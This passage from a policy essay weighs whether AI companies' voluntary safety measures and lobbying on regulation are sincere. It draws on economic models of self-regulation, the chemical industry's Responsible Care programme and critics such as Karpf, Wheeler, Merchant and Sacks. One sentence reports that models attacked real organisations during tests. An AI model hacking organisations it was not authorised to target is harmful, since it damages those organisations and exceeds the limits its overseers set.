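The campaign against Bores is direct evidence that some investors and executives tried to stop the people who write AI laws. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI as a company, because Brockman gave his own money. But Brockman also signed the November 2026 post calling for shared limits on superintelligence, and a legislator weighing that request could reasonably ask why he had helped fund opponents of a modest disclosure law.

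| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Google and Meta opposed; Musk cautiously supported |
| State laws, 2025 | Opposed the ten-year moratorium; endorsed SB 53 | Asked for relief from state rules | – |
| Political spending | $20 million to a group that favours safeguards | Its president helped to fund Leading the Future | Meta funded its own committees |
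| Federal power to block a model, 2026 | In favour, on changing terms | Absent from its June blueprint | – |

These differences make it misleading to accuse the whole industry of bad faith. The charge has some force against OpenAI, whose support for public authority fell as public expertise rose, but less against Anthropic.

### How self-regulation can head off a law

Economists have studied how voluntary measures can delay or prevent regulation even if nobody lies. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett model the process as a sequence of three decisions:

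1. Companies choose how much to restrain themselves voluntarily.
2. The public decides whether to organise and campaign for a law, which costs time and money.
3. If the public does organise, it and the companies lobby the government, which then sets a mandatory standard.

The companies can work out the later steps in advance. People will campaign for a law only if it would improve on the voluntary measures by more than the campaign costs. The companies can therefore prevent a campaign with measures weaker than the law, as long as the remaining improvement isn't worth campaigning for.

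In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a strict law would give the public safety worth 100 units and cost the companies 50. A successful campaign for the law would cost the public 40. Without self-regulation, the public would campaign and end up with 60 after its costs. If the companies voluntarily provide safety worth 61, a law would add only 39, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the public doesn't campaign. If costs rise in proportion to safety, the companies spend about 30 instead of 50, and the public is slightly better off, with 61 instead of 60.

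Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which this result holds, so self-regulation that prevents a law can benefit everyone. They also found that in the late 1980s and early 1990s, toxic chemical releases fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. Companies seemed to restrain themselves more where the threat of a campaign for regulation was more credible. But if organising a campaign is very expensive, companies can do little and still avoid a law. In the example, if a campaign cost 90, voluntary safety worth 11 would be enough.

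Parts of this model fit AI well. Safety frameworks, the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord are voluntary measures that make a law look less necessary. OpenAI used voluntary commitments this way in its letter against SB 1047. Campaigning is also hard, because the subject is technical and the harm is mostly in the future.

But the reassuring conclusion depends on assumptions that don't hold for AI companies. In the model, people know how much safety the voluntary measures provide. If they believe a framework provides 61 units of safety when it provides only 30, they will skip a campaign that would have left them with 60, and the companies will have gained by misleading them. With AI, nobody outside the companies can measure this accurately, and the companies may be wrong too.

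Voluntary measures also have to last. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep it after campaigners stop pressing, but an AI developer can quickly rewrite a policy. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than three years after adopting its first policy. Many of the people whom an AI catastrophe could harm live in countries whose governments can't regulate the developers, so the harm to them adds little to the threat of a law.

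### The Responsible Care programme

Self-regulation can fail even when an industry has strong reasons to make it work. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution, accident prevention and related subjects. The programme had no outside inspection in its early years and no effective way to punish members that ignored the codes.

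Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies, allowing for differences in size and type of production. They found that the companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same lines of business, and that after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. This is probably because a poor performer could share the programme's good name without paying for better equipment.

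Their result covers only pollution. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that plants in the programme had substantially fewer accidents than comparable plants outside it. Accidents can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If that explains the difference, developers should be better at preventing failures that embarrass or damage them, such as the theft of a model, than at preventing a customer's biological attack in another country.

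The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among developers. Every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to it, according to Lawfare, but it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Like Responsible Care, it has no sanctions. Its pattern of membership is different, since xAI doesn't have a reputation for being the most careful lab. Half a dozen companies may also find it easier to watch one another than more than a hundred would.

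King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because a 1986 federal law made factories report their toxic releases. No comparable public data exist on how often people misuse frontier models, so AI companies could have the same problem as Responsible Care without anyone being able to show it.

### The critics

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks this settles very little. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei puts commercial ambition ahead of that concern, since he is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. In Karpf's reading, every proposal in Amodei's September plan benefits Anthropic, and the company could revise any that got in its way. He expects that voluntary evaluators not backed by the threat of government penalties would resemble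 Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Karpf's alternative is strict liability rules that the government enforces. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he writes that companies facing ruinous fines when their products hack websites would slow themselves down, and that the industry will never ask for such penalties. The government could write and enforce these rules without first becoming expert in AI, because a court doesn't need to know how a model works to establish that it broke into a website. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already be much more aggressive.

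Karpf's remedy, fines after the fact, has the same defects as negligence law as a control on catastrophe, so it suits hacking better than pandemics. He also slightly overstates the companies' resistance, because Anthropic asked California in 2024 to make developers share liability for catastrophes. But that liability would have depended on a flaw in the company's safety plan, which is milder than what Karpf wants. Two and a half months after Karpf wrote, Amodei also proposed giving the government power to block training and releases, which could hurt Anthropic as much as anyone.

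Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, is less interested in motives. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Wheeler and Levin, 2024) calls for a supervised process for developing standards, a market that rewards companies for exceeding them, and continuous oversight of compliance. Companies could contribute the technical knowledge while a public body supervised the process and decided whether the result was good enough. The process could start before the public body had much expertise of its own. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (September 2026) stresses that AI labs must make decisions in the public interest.

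His plan weakens the interim argument's premise about expertise, but a supervisor that depends on companies for its knowledge may approve whatever they propose. The supervisor would need at least enough specialists of its own to recognise a weak standard.

The journalist Brian Merchant takes the most suspicious view of the three. In a 2023 *Los Angeles Times* column, *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be*, he argued that apocalyptic warnings work as marketing. A company that says its product could threaten humanity is also telling customers that the product is powerful enough to be worth buying. This would explain why executives talk so much about catastrophe while continuing their work.

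Merchant wrote before models could do much real damage. By 2026 a public institute had measured serious hacking abilities, and models had attacked real organisations during tests, so the danger is no longer just a company claim. A narrower version of his point about incentives still holds. When companies warn that AI is uniquely dangerous and hard to understand, they also imply to legislators that only its makers are qualified to manage it, and the interim argument starts from that premise.

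### The opposite charge

AI companies behaved in 2026 in ways that would be odd if they simply wanted to avoid oversight. Amodei wrote in June that dangerous releases "should be blocked or reversed" if they don't meet high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). By July, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The resistance came largely from the Trump administration, which publicly opposed anything like "an FDA for AI". Officials privately conceded that a completely hands-off policy was untenable, and they had twice improvised restrictions that summer after new models raised cybersecurity fears.

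The Hoover Institution notes that the president withdrew a more ambitious draft of his June executive order because he didn't want to obstruct American leadership in AI. The final order specified that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. So in 2026 the US government declined a power that at least one leading developer was asking it to take.

Companies also risk little by making such requests when the government is likely to refuse. Axios described Amodei's June proposals as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and such requests may then become riskier. The companies' response to a strong bill that could pass will be better evidence of their sincerity than anything they have written so far.

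David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accuses the companies of wanting regulation for selfish reasons. He called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that these would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

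The arithmetic behind this is sound. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion, but 40% for a start-up earning $50 million. The effect depends on whom the law covers, though, and Anthropic's June framework would exempt a start-up of that size. For a growing rival at the framework's $500 million revenue threshold, the cost would be 4% of revenue, which would still be a burden. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it left out smaller models, so a law that satisfied Sacks on this point would face Newsom's objection.

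Sacks, a government adviser rather than a developer, also argues that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, which is the point of Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he puts responsibility for safety on developers and says the alarm about AI is "becoming a panic". His position therefore leaves the risk tolerance with companies permanently, not just until a regulator is ready, as the interim argument would.

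### Whether both charges can be true

The critics who suspect delay think companies benefit from a lack of rules, while Sacks thinks they benefit from having them. Both could be right, because a company could resist a regulator while it is catching up and ask for one once it leads, when the costs fall more heavily on the companies behind it. It could also want a law that requires expensive procedures, which smaller rivals struggle to afford, but gives no official the power to reject the company's own judgement about risk.

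Anthropic's October draft comes close to that description. It would have required registered evaluators, displaced some state laws and left most decisions about risk with the developer. Amodei's November principles, by contrast, include a broad government power to block a leading company's models. It is hard to see why a company would want that power under either theory, because the largest developers would be the first to face it. The principles therefore count against both charges, at least until Anthropic puts them into a bill.

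Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, concludes that the government should regulate AI but not leave the design of the regulation to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah takes the risk of regulatory capture seriously but does not treat it as a reason to have no regulator, an outcome that would suit a company that wants delay.

### What a motive can and can't disprove

Even a clear selfish motive would not refute the interim argument by itself. A landlord who says that a town has no fire inspector may benefit if that is true, but anyone can check by calling the town hall. Whether a public body has the expertise and authority to set a risk tolerance can also be checked independently. The answer depends on the powers of the European Commission and the skills of UK AISI, whatever the motives of AI executives.

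A company's motive matters more when outsiders have to rely on its word. When a developer estimates that its new model carries little risk, or that its rivals are much more dangerous, nobody else has the records to check the estimate fully. Listeners should trust the estimate less because the developer profits from a low figure, and they should ask for the evidence.

The argument also assumes that developers are not themselves the reason no competent body exists. In California, this is partly false. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill that would have created a specialist board, and Anthropic asked the state to drop the division proposed before the board. At the federal level, the White House and Congress are more responsible, though investors and at least one senior OpenAI executive spent heavily to influence who sits in Congress.

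The premise that the government's absence forced the decision on developers is also more plausible for some developers than for others. Anthropic can say with some justification that it has asked for a regulator and not received one. Meta has a much weaker claim, because it opposed SB 1047 and then funded candidates friendly to its industry.
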